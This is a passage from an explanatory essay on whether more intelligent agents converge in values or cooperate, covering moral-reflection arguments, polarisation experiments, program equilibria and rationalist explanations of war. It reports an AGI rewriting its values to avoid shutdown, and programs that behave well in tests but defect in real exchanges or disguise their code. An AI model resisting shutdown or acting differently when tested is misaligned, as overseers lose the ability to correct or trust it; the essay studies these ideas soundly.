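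History is also harder to interpret than Pinker's argument suggests. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what makes the future good, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that attitudes to slavery, civil rights and women have improved over the past few centuries, and that many societies have moved towards liberal values. But they offer three explanations that have little to do with better moral reasoning. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade when economies change. Or countries may have conformed to each other's values in order to trade and avoid war.

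MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which had long endorsed polygamy. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy, so someone who compared only the beliefs before and after could mistake a change that began under pressure for the result of reflection.

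They also point out that past moral progress often depended on people who could speak up for themselves through protest, strikes and argument. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this, so moral concern may not extend to them if it grows only when excluded groups demand it.

### Why people ask for reflection

Oesterheld thinks that agents who want society to act on more considered values are probably much more common than agents who want the reverse. His main evidence is that humans think about morality and engage with one another's moral views. He doesn't know how much insect suffering should count or how ethics should deal with infinite quantities, so he would benefit if more people worked on such questions.

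He then cautions that many people may favour moral debate because they expect to win it. They might not hold their position if they did not think it had the better arguments. But they cannot all be right, and those who learned that they would lose might stop wanting the debate.

Suppose two movements with incompatible aims each think they have a 70 per cent chance of prevailing after a long public debate, and each would agree to accept the result only if it thought its chance was better than even. Both would agree, but their chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them is too confident. If greater intelligence made both good enough at forecasting to agree on the true odds, say 60 to 40, the weaker one would withdraw, and they would lose a procedure that both had supported.

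This suggests that people should agree on a procedure early. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that nobody yet knows what they would value after reflection, so people may be much more willing to adopt a widely endorsed method of reflecting now than after they see their own results. But an early agreement helps only if the losers later keep to it.

Reflection may also narrow people's values. Oesterheld remarks that most people care about fewer things than a compromise between many agents would include, especially if they have thought about morality. Some who reflect become utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, and others follow Kant's categorical imperative. Someone without a moral theory who cares a little about welfare, promises, beauty and tradition has something in common with almost everyone. If she becomes a strict utilitarian and her neighbour a strict Kantian,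 they may each be more consistent than before but have less in common. Oesterheld is mainly a utilitarian, but he thinks his argument for compromise favours encouraging people to hold a mixture of values.

### Would longer reflection lead to the same place?

People with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement will weaken as people become more capable. Good health is useful for almost any purpose, so someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences will both want hospitals. Once disease is rare and technology can shape lives in detail, the first may want a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second may find nearly worthless. On this view, people's deeper values already differ, but the difference is hard to see while they all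 lack the same basic things.

They also argue that people have done so little moral reflection so far that their present closeness is weak evidence they would stay close after much more. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may not be. In a simple model, each person's view moves in small random steps, independently of everyone else's. The average distance between two views that start together then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave them ten times as far apart on average.

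The model shows how views could move apart without anyone making a mistake, but it assumes that nothing draws them together, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments pulled everyone towards the same position, the distance between their views would level off.

The answer depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, people who reflect well may come to hold the same moral beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this would be enough to bring them closer, because the truth might strike most people as strange and fail to move them. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby motivated not to do it. If so, people who suspect morality will be demanding have a reason not to find out. Other philosophers think a person can judge an act wrong and remain unmoved, as seems to happen when someone agrees that she ought to give more to charity and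 then doesn't.

If there are no such facts, what a person ought to value might instead depend on what she would want after ideal reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite in support of their view, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no single answer to which reflection counts as ideal. Someone has to decide how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple principle, which experiences to seek out, and how much a person can change before her later values are no longer a guide to what she should value now. The order of experiences may matter too. A farmer who spends a month with animal-rights campaigners and then a month in a slaughterhouse might end up with different values than if he had done the same things in reverse.

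More information does not settle these choices. A trial can show which of two people is right about how long a drug prolongs life, but no similar test can show whether reflection should give priority to consistency or to their present attachments. They could ask which method they would choose after reflecting, but they would need a method of reflection to answer that.

People who end up with the same moral theory may still want different worlds. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. To want the same world, they would also have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. If each view implies a very specific best use of resources, a small disagreement about these details could lead each person to see the other's ideal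 world as mostly wasted.

This argument is strongest for people who want every resource put to its most valuable possible use, and weaker for people with more modest aims. Many methods of reflection could lead people to reject torture and pointless destruction, even if they still disagreed about the best life. That limited agreement would be enough to end many of the harms people now do to one another.

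Better advice from advanced AI might help by correcting factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to reduce disagreement. But people choose advisers as politicians do, to help them act on their outlook rather than overturn it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a woman buying her partner a birthday present. She may suspect that after thousands of years of ethical reflection she would see no reason to put her partner ahead of anyone else, but she will probably still buy the present.

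### Trading without agreement

For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people will come to hold the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. They are more hopeful that a minority will, and that this minority will trade with everyone else. For example, most people might be content with one galaxy full of flourishing societies, while a small group of utilitarians wants to create as much welfare as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach, each side gets nearly everything it wants without changing its values.

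Trade works less well if both sides want as much as possible. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. Each would score the world at 100 if everything served its own aim, so without a deal each scores it at 50. They can both do better only if some use of resources serves both aims well. If a society of blissful and wise people scored 80 on each scale, both groups would gain 30 by building it everywhere. If the best mixture scored 45 on each, they would do better to keep their own halves.

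Partial convergence can therefore make a bargain harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie may have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, whose values seem closer to hers, because no act of worship can serve both gods. The sisters would likewise become rivals if reflection led the bird-lover to want to grow wheat too, unless each stopped caring whose wheat it was.

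If reflection leads people to share an impartial aim, such as ending malaria, they can pool their resources, but if it leads them each to want the same thing for themselves, they become rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the desires people still have once they are very wealthy may not be altruistic. Some people might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or larger monuments than their rivals have.

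They also think that threats could destroy most of what trade would gain. Suppose that carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources to produce whatever some moral view considers worst. If good and bad count equally, the total value on that view falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If the bad counts a hundred times as much, the total falls to 99 − 100 = −1, so the whole future is worse than nothing. Reflection could reduce this danger by making people less willing to threaten, or increase it by only making them clearer about what others fear.

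MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that he thinks trade and partial agreement could make the future much better even if moral views never fully converge.

### What happens when people think about opposing evidence

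Oesterheld worries that moral debate could push people further apart. He cites two studies, one of which is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. The students then read details and criticisms of each study, rated it, and wrote down their reasons.

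Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, report the original results on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points higher for quality than the study against it, while opponents rated the study against it 1.8 points higher. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Reading the same evidence seemed to have driven the two groups apart.

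The students' first reactions suggest how this could happen. After seeing only the findings, both groups reported moving towards each study's conclusion, but by different amounts:

| | After the study for deterrence | After the study against deterrence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters of the death penalty** | +1.3 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| **Opponents of the death penalty** | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

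So people's views can move further apart without either side rejecting unwelcome evidence, if each gives more weight to the evidence it likes. The pattern became more pronounced after the students read the details and criticisms, and each group reported that even the unfavourable study had strengthened its original view.

Guess and Coppock gave 118 people, 50 supporters and 68 opponents, the same kind of mixed evidence. They found the same pattern with larger shifts, as supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But they dispute what this means, because everyone in the original experiment read both studies, leaving no similar group that had read something else for comparison. The students also reported how much their attitudes had changed, rather than stating their attitudes before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared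 attitudes before and after has found polarisation.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Two further experiments, on gun laws and the minimum wage, also found no sign of people moving away from unwelcome evidence. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) found that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguish this from the less worrying case of someone with no opinion forming a moderate one.

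People may still judge evidence unfairly. Guess and Coppock's participants rated studies that supported their views as better, by about 3 points on each side. A person can think a study is poor and still move a little towards its conclusion. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and judge them weaker. People may therefore use extra thinking time to defend their position.

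Guess and Coppock varied the information people received, and their result is good evidence that opposing information does not usually make people more extreme. It does not show what prolonged moral reflection would do. The death-penalty experiments did not compare people who reflected with people who did not, and no participant met someone with the opposing view.

### Does skill with evidence help?

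Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) addressed intelligence more directly in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They measured people's numeracy, or skill in using quantitative information, and asked them to interpret a study's results. Some people were told the figures came from a test of a skin treatment, and others were told the same figures came from a test of a gun ban. The most numerate people should be the least politically divided if public disputes come from poor understanding, but they might be as divided as others, or more so, if people use their skills to protect their group's beliefs.

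People interpreted the figures about guns differently depending on their politics, and the gap was wider among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues conclude that these people used their skill selectively, when it would yield the answer that suited their politics. The experiment assigned topics at random but only measured numeracy. More numerate people may also differ in how much they follow politics or identify with a party, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the same people became more numerate. Again, nobody discussed the figures with a political opponent.

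In a preregistered replication, Persson and colleagues (2021) found little support for the claim that the most numerate people are the most polarised, so it would be rash to conclude that ability makes political bias worse. But even if able people are no more biased than others, that doesn't show that ability removes bias, which an argument for convergence through intelligence would need to show.

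People's reasons for resisting persuasion may matter more than how well they reason. Results in *When Beliefs Yield* suggest that people resist partly to maintain their identity. Someone who thinks that changing her mind about guns would make her a traitor to her friends has a good personal reason to keep her view, however well she interprets data. She might reflect differently among people who would not punish her for changing her mind.

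### Talking with opponents

In 2019, researchers including the political scientist James Fishkin tested a very different kind of reflection by bringing together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend called "America in One Room". The participants read briefing materials, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned experts on five national issues. They and a control group that did not attend answered the same survey questions before and after the event. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report that participants' opinions on policy moved substantially closer together, and that supporters of each party came to dislike the other party much less.

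This is the most encouraging of these results, and the only one that involved sustained contact between opponents. But participants also had balanced information, time to think and moderators, and they knew researchers were watching. Because the comparison group stayed at home, we can't tell which of these mattered. The event also did not vary intelligence, and people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be unusually willing to listen.

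Together, the experiments support structured discussion with opponents more than private study of mixed evidence as a way to bring people closer. This compares whole settings, because none of the experiments assigned some people to reflect alone and others to reflect on the same material together. The result also fits the finding about identity, because a moderated group can make it easier to concede a point. An intelligent agent that reflected only with copies of itself, or with advisers chosen for sharing its outlook, would not have this kind of discussion.

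These studies provide much less evidence about basic values. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a question of fact, and two people who care equally about innocent lives can disagree about the policy because they disagree about deterrence. If evidence changes both their opinions, their values may not have changed. Opinions on the minimum wage also mix values with guesses about prices and jobs. To detect a change in values, an experimenter would have to hold the facts fixed and ask people to choose between outcomes, such as one more job or a higher wage for ten people who already have jobs. The experimenter would then have to ask again months later, after the participants had gone back to their friends.

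The drop in hostility at "America in One Room" is more relevant to the other effect of reflection, in which people keep their values but treat each other better. People who feel less hostile towards their opponents may be more willing to bargain with them, but a survey of feelings doesn't test whether they would concede anything. The participants also shared a country, a language and many ordinary wishes. An agent that wanted only paperclips might understand its opponents perfectly after the same discussions and still feel no warmer towards them.

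## Can more capable agents make promises that others can trust?

People whose values stay different can still gain from a deal if each can trust the other to keep it. Suppose Rose promises to give Bill her red cap in exchange for his blue one. She does better by keeping her cap whatever he does, and he knows this, so her promise gives him no reason to hand over his. He needs a credible commitment from her, which is one that binds her and that he has reason to believe. People often use courts and deposits to make such commitments, but rival states usually have no court that can enforce their promises.

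Capable artificial agents might be able to trust each other's promises without a court to enforce them. A person can't directly show others that she means to keep a promise, but a computer program could let others read the code that determines what it does. This is perhaps the strongest theoretical reason to expect more intelligent agents to cooperate better.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from a fact about computers that he traces to John von Neumann. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Suppose Bill and Rose don't choose directly what to do with their caps. Each writes a program instead, and a computer shows each program the text of the other and then runs both. They both submit this program:

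*If the other program's text is identical to mine, give the cap. Otherwise, keep it.*

The texts match, so both programs give and each player gets 2. If Rose submits a different program, however clever, its text won't match Bill's, so his program keeps his cap. She then gets 1 if her program keeps her cap and 0 if it gives the cap away. Both are less than 2, so she has no reason to switch, and the same is true of Bill. This is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium between computer programs that can read one another before they act.

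In the original game, nothing Rose did could affect Bill's choice, but here, changing her program also changes what his program does. The punishment comes in the same round as the offence, so cooperation doesn't depend on the players meeting again. Causal decision theorists can accept the argument as well as evidential ones, because Rose's choice of program causes Bill's program to respond.

Tennenholtz extends the result to other games. A player's threat point is the highest payoff they can secure when everyone else tries to keep it low, which is 1 in the exchange of caps. For any combination of strategies that gives all players at least their threat points, he constructs a program that plays its part against exact copies of itself and punishes anyone who submits a different program.

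### From matching text to proving behaviour

Exact copying requires the programmers to agree on every character. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that even a comment, which the computer ignores, breaks the match. If Bill adds a comment with his name, both programs keep their caps and each player gets 1. Two agents from different developers would hardly ever match.

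A better program would check what the other program does, not how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

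It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Bill's gives its cap if it can prove that Rose's will, which depends on whether Rose's can prove that Bill's will, and so on. It looks as though neither could ever finish its proof. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots give their caps:

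1. Suppose P had a proof. Each FairBot would find it and so learn that the other gives.
2. Each would then give its own cap, so P would be true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning because it can describe both programs. It therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P. Both FairBots find that proof and give their caps.

Löb's argument proves P without assuming it, though it may look circular. It needs only a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof. Together with L, this gives a proof of P. We already know that if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This last statement is L, so we have proved L. Since L now has a proof, P is true.

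The two FairBots don't need to share any code, but they do need to search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch therefore studied programs that consider only proofs up to some length k. These programs can still cooperate, because Löb's argument doesn't require an endless chain of programs proving things about each other, which no short proof could contain. The proof has to mention the limit k, but writing out a number takes few symbols (a million has only seven digits), so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives this result again for a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Two copies of it cooperate when k is large.

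This is a clear case in which reasoners with more computing power can cooperate and weaker ones may not. But the number of possible proofs grows very quickly with their length, and Duclaux and colleagues say that completing such a search is computationally impractical. They proved what the programs would do without running them.

They also show that the outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects, so it seems more trusting than DupocBot. When the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, each program becomes the other and every proof becomes an equally long proof, so the two must do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. In the exchange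 of caps, CupodBot would get 0 and DupocBot 3.

Two CupodBots also do badly, because both defect. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it if their search limit is large enough. Löb's theorem can therefore lead to mutual defection as easily as mutual cooperation, depending on how the programmers wrote the rule.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of using proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If the probability is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, the simulations run about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates outright, and every level above then cooperates too. A program that always defects has an expected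 payoff of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against this program, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

### How much conditional promises can achieve

Businesses already make promises that depend on what others promise, as when a shop offers to match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) examines what players could achieve with the best possible devices for making such promises. A device could be a program, a contract or a lawyer with fixed instructions.

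"A Commitment Folk Theorem" proves that for any two-player game with finitely many strategies, a single set of commitment devices can support every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs. This means that for each such pair, the game of choosing devices has a Nash equilibrium that produces it. A pair is feasible if the players could reach it by some joint plan, including one that depends on a coin toss. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them to. Using the devices is voluntary, so either player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

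The theorem assumes that both players know the game and its payoffs, and that each device can identify the other. It also requires each device to respond to the other device, not to the action the other device takes. To see why, suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If each shop instead promises to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement, both charge $450.

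Easton and Weston could use such a device to choose a market square. In an example adapted from Kalai and colleagues, each town submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, with a contract that sends both towns to Easton's square if the numbers match and to Weston's if they don't. A town that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting its own square, whatever the other town submits, so it can expect an average of 36.5, the same as from taking turns. If each town's program tossed its own coin, as in Tennenholtz's construction, the towns would often go to different squares, and the best equal result would be 18.25.

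None of these results requires the players to share values or feel sympathy for each other. FairBot doesn't use the payoffs at all. In more complicated games, though, the players need to know what their partner would dislike, because the agreement depends on being able to punish.

Players may also hide facts about themselves. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing some territory. The second has a strong army but can prove this only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. Suppose the weak point is in one of two places, and the first country gains 4 from a surprise attack on the right place but loses 5 from one on the wrong place. Without an inspection it would have to guess and would lose half a point on average, so it doesn't launch a surprise attack. After an inspection it could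 gain 4 for certain. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the first thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it offers less territory than the second will accept, and they fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that reveal private information only to suitable partners. The second country could show its army only to a country whose device had already committed it to a fair division and no surprise attack. They prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player, knowing only their own private information, could expect if the others punished them. These include all the efficient ones, where no player can do better without another doing worse. If one player deviates, the others share their information only with each other and punish the deviator.

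The assumptions are demanding. The players must start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding, be unable to fake what they disclose, and share a source of randomness. They must also be able to make their promises and disclosures depend on one another's devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system has this degree of transparency and commitment, and they offer their result as an ideal standard.

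They also construct programs that achieve nearly the same thing without requiring exact copies. Like the simulating program, these programs cooperate outright with a small probability, so a deviator can sometimes take advantage of them. If that probability is 1 per cent, a player who deviates gains at most about 2 per cent of the game's highest payoff.

### Which agreement would they choose?

These theorems show that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will choose them. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Bill and Rose both submit programs that always keep the cap, neither can gain by changing only their own program.

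The same methods can support unequal deals. Suppose Bill demands that Rose use a program that always gives. If she does, his program keeps 40 per cent of the time, and if she uses any other program, his always keeps. Bill can expect 2.4 and Rose 1.2 if she accepts. She would get at most 1 by refusing, so accepting is her best response. But Rose could also write a program that makes the same demand of Bill. If both insist, neither uses the program the other demands, so both programs keep and each player gets 1.

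Kalai and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think this is unlikely if the two can't talk first, but fairly likely if they can, even though nothing they say is binding. Talking is less certain to help Easton and Weston. The theorem allows any odds in their lottery, from always using Easton's square to always using Weston's, so each has a reason to hold out for better odds.

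Duclaux and colleagues simulated how eight programs might spread through a population. The programs included DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. They played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and those that earned more than average became more common. The equilibria included full cooperation, full defection and a mixture in which both sides cooperated about 61 per cent of the time, but every simulated population reached full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did.

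This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which programs could compete, and a more inventive population might contain better exploiters. Agreement was also easy in this game, because mutual cooperation is the obvious target and gives both players the same payoff. In a similar simulation of the two towns, the programs would have to agree on whose square to use.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let language models write the programs. They tested how well leading models could predict and classify programs, then studied the strategies that models submitted against each other in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs were cooperative, some simply maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. A deceptive program can succeed even when its code is open if its reader misjudges what it will do, so the outcome may depend on whether models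 improve faster at reading code or at disguising it. These games assign the players their payoffs, so they don't test models that care about different things. Later experiments show that language models play differently when they choose their moves directly.

Models can also help write the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues had models from Anthropic's Claude family write most of about 159,000 lines of Lean. This language lets a computer check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The work took about two months, which suggests that proofs about other agents could take much less work to produce, though these proofs were about short programs designed for study.

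### Agreements that change what an agent wants

Two agents could also entrust their agreement to a successor that wants to carry it out. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could write a treaty, build a new system whose goal is to follow it, and transfer their resources to that system. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep its word, and the successor would have no goal that breaking the treaty would serve. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post about worlds with several powerful AI systems, mentions a similar idea, in which agents merge their utility functions. It also suggests that agents of similar ability could build a shared arbiter to verify their promises, since each could watch the construction and make sure that no other agent secretly biased it. Agents could watch the construction of a treaty successor for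 the same reason.

Under a treaty to maximise a weighted sum, the successor might turn all the steel into paperclips and leave one party with nothing, as in the example of the three people who sent each other cake. The agents could avoid this by fixing each one's share of the steel. They would still have to transfer their resources safely, because either could hold some back and attack once the other had given up its own. Transferring them in small steps would limit what each could lose at once.

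Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an artificial agent might change its own values to become a better partner. They imagine an agent that wants only paperclips, and programmers who are about to switch it off. The agent could promise to look after the programmers' welfare, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was too powerful to switch off, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give their welfare as much weight as paperclips. It makes more paperclips this way than it would if they switched it off, so the change is worthwhile even by its old values.

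Pretending to have changed would work only if the programmers couldn't tell the difference, because they are responding to the change itself. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that should hold in most cases for an agent to have this reason to change. The agent must expect the change to serve its present values, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would fail the second condition, so it would have no such reason to change.

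If Miller and colleagues are right, an agent's intelligence can affect its values through bargaining, without any moral insight. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They accept that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence could occur in some environment, but deny that every combination is possible in every environment. They think that agents among many closely matched competitors might come to have nearly the same utility function, one suited to winning allies and surviving.

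Agents can also use the same ability less cooperatively. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make that change, they get nothing. An agent could also make itself willing to carry out threats even when doing so would hurt it, or unwilling to give in to threats.

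An agent also wouldn't always want to make itself honest. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if unsure which it faces. Suppose the defender loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. A defender who can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that it is weak, and the defender loses 5 on average. If everyone knows the defender might lie, its announcements carry no information, so the attacker raids the fields and the defender loses only 2.

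Later changes to an agent's values can also defeat the purpose of the first. In another example, a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker each adopt half of the other's goal. A third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They accept, because their new, shared values make the extra thumbtacks worth it, and the original paperclip-maker ends up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that its original values would oppose, but keeping its old values in force this way might make its partners trust it less.

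### Is this the code that runs?

All these methods depend on others being able to see what an agent will do. Rose could give Bill the code for FairBot and run a different program. She could also change her utility function and leave a hidden program to change it back. Tennenholtz avoids the first problem by having one computer run both programs and assuming that the players carry out whatever the programs choose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, in practice, agents would have to demonstrate that the code they share governs their behaviour. Nobody has yet shown how an agent could verify this in general.

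Seeing part of the code may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the exchange of caps, both players keep their caps. Testing doesn't necessarily help, because Rose could write a program that gives its cap in every test and keeps it in the real exchange. Testing can help if her program can't tell a test from the real exchange. DiGiovanni and Clifton use this idea when they prevent their programs from detecting how deep they are in a chain of simulations.

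Even partial transparency can be useful. In further simulations, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. Except in narrow ranges at low transparency, more information led to more cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in the one the population reached.

Agents could also agree to run their programs on shared computers. A smart contract is a program that many computers run jointly, so no single party can secretly replace it. It can reliably release money it already holds, but it can't prevent physical actions, such as an army's advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. This would protect the agents' secrets, but each agent would still need to know that the box was secure and that each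 copy matched the original agent.

Modern AI systems have more difficulty making promises that others can trust, because their behaviour comes from vast numbers of learned parameters rather than a short list of rules. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a paper on training agents to make commitments, warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

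The incompatibility described in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) could be worst between agents from developers who never worked together. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that such agents might understand each other less well than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together. Greater intelligence may not make up for this. The post points out that people have billions of neurons but still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302. An arbiter might therefore need far more computing power than the agents it examines, and could cost more than their agreements are worth.

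The post suggests that agents might rely on chains of trust, in which two agents who can't read each other make a deal through a third that understands both. They might also redesign themselves to be easier to read, if the gains from trade were large enough. But an agent could set a trap elsewhere before making itself transparent, and a more capable agent might hide its intentions from a weaker one. Even if the redesign worked, the post predicts that early AI systems will be poor at making credible commitments despite being superhuman in other ways. There could then be a period when agents are able to do each other great harm but can't yet prove that they won't.

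## Why might very capable agents still fight?

Suppose the sisters who inherited the river land go to court. Each pays a lawyer, and the judge divides the land in a way they could have agreed on without that expense. War is wasteful in the same way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight, since both sides know that war is costly and could instead agree on roughly the outcome they expect from it.

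Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the first state would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states fractions c₁ and c₂ of what the prize is worth to them. Both then prefer peace if the first state's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists if war costs both states something, they can divide the prize in any proportion, and neither would rather gamble than receive the gamble's average value for certain.

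This also applies to agents with different values, because each weighs the losses from war against how much it cares about the prize. An agent that cares about almost nothing else will give little weight to those losses, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. But Fearon notes that most disputes have several parts and that states can trade one for another, as the sisters could trade marsh for dry ground.

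An explanation of war therefore has to show why states don't agree on something that both prefer. The lack of a world government to stop them doesn't explain this, and neither does each side's expectation of gain. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks the same question about artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. He calls a conflict costly if every party prefers some other available outcome. He traces costly conflict between rational agents to private information about strength or willingness to fight, an inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination, where peaceful agreements are available but the agents fail to settle on the same one. Some agents may also have preferences that favour conflict.

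Clifton uses the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues to argue informally that this list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. If every equilibrium involves fighting, the agents must lack something the theorem requires: knowledge of each other's payoffs, conditional promises or a shared coin to toss. If a peaceful equilibrium exists and they still fight, they have failed to coordinate on it.

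### What one side knows and the other doesn't

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 to each, and each would win a war half the time. War costs A 10. It costs B either 5 or 40, and only B knows which. A can therefore expect 40 from war, while B can expect 45 if its costs are low and 10 if they are high. A makes a single offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least as good as war. A's payoffs are:

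| | B's costs are low | B's costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers 45** | 55 (B accepts) | 55 (B accepts) |
| **A offers 10** | 40 (war) | 90 (B accepts) |

If h is the probability that B's costs are high, A can expect 90h + 40(1 − h) from the low offer, which is more than 55 when h is above 0.3. If h is 0.5, A can expect 65, so it makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. A and a low-cost B would both have preferred an even split to this war, but A made no mistake given what it knew.

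A could ask B whether its costs are high or low, but B would say they were low either way, because a high-cost B gets 45 if A believes this and 10 if A doesn't. Fearon shows in a similar model that announcements generally don't change the chance of war if a state loses and risks nothing by making them. A signal that involves some loss or risk can be more informative, but only if a state less willing to fight would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops meets this condition because it could start a war.

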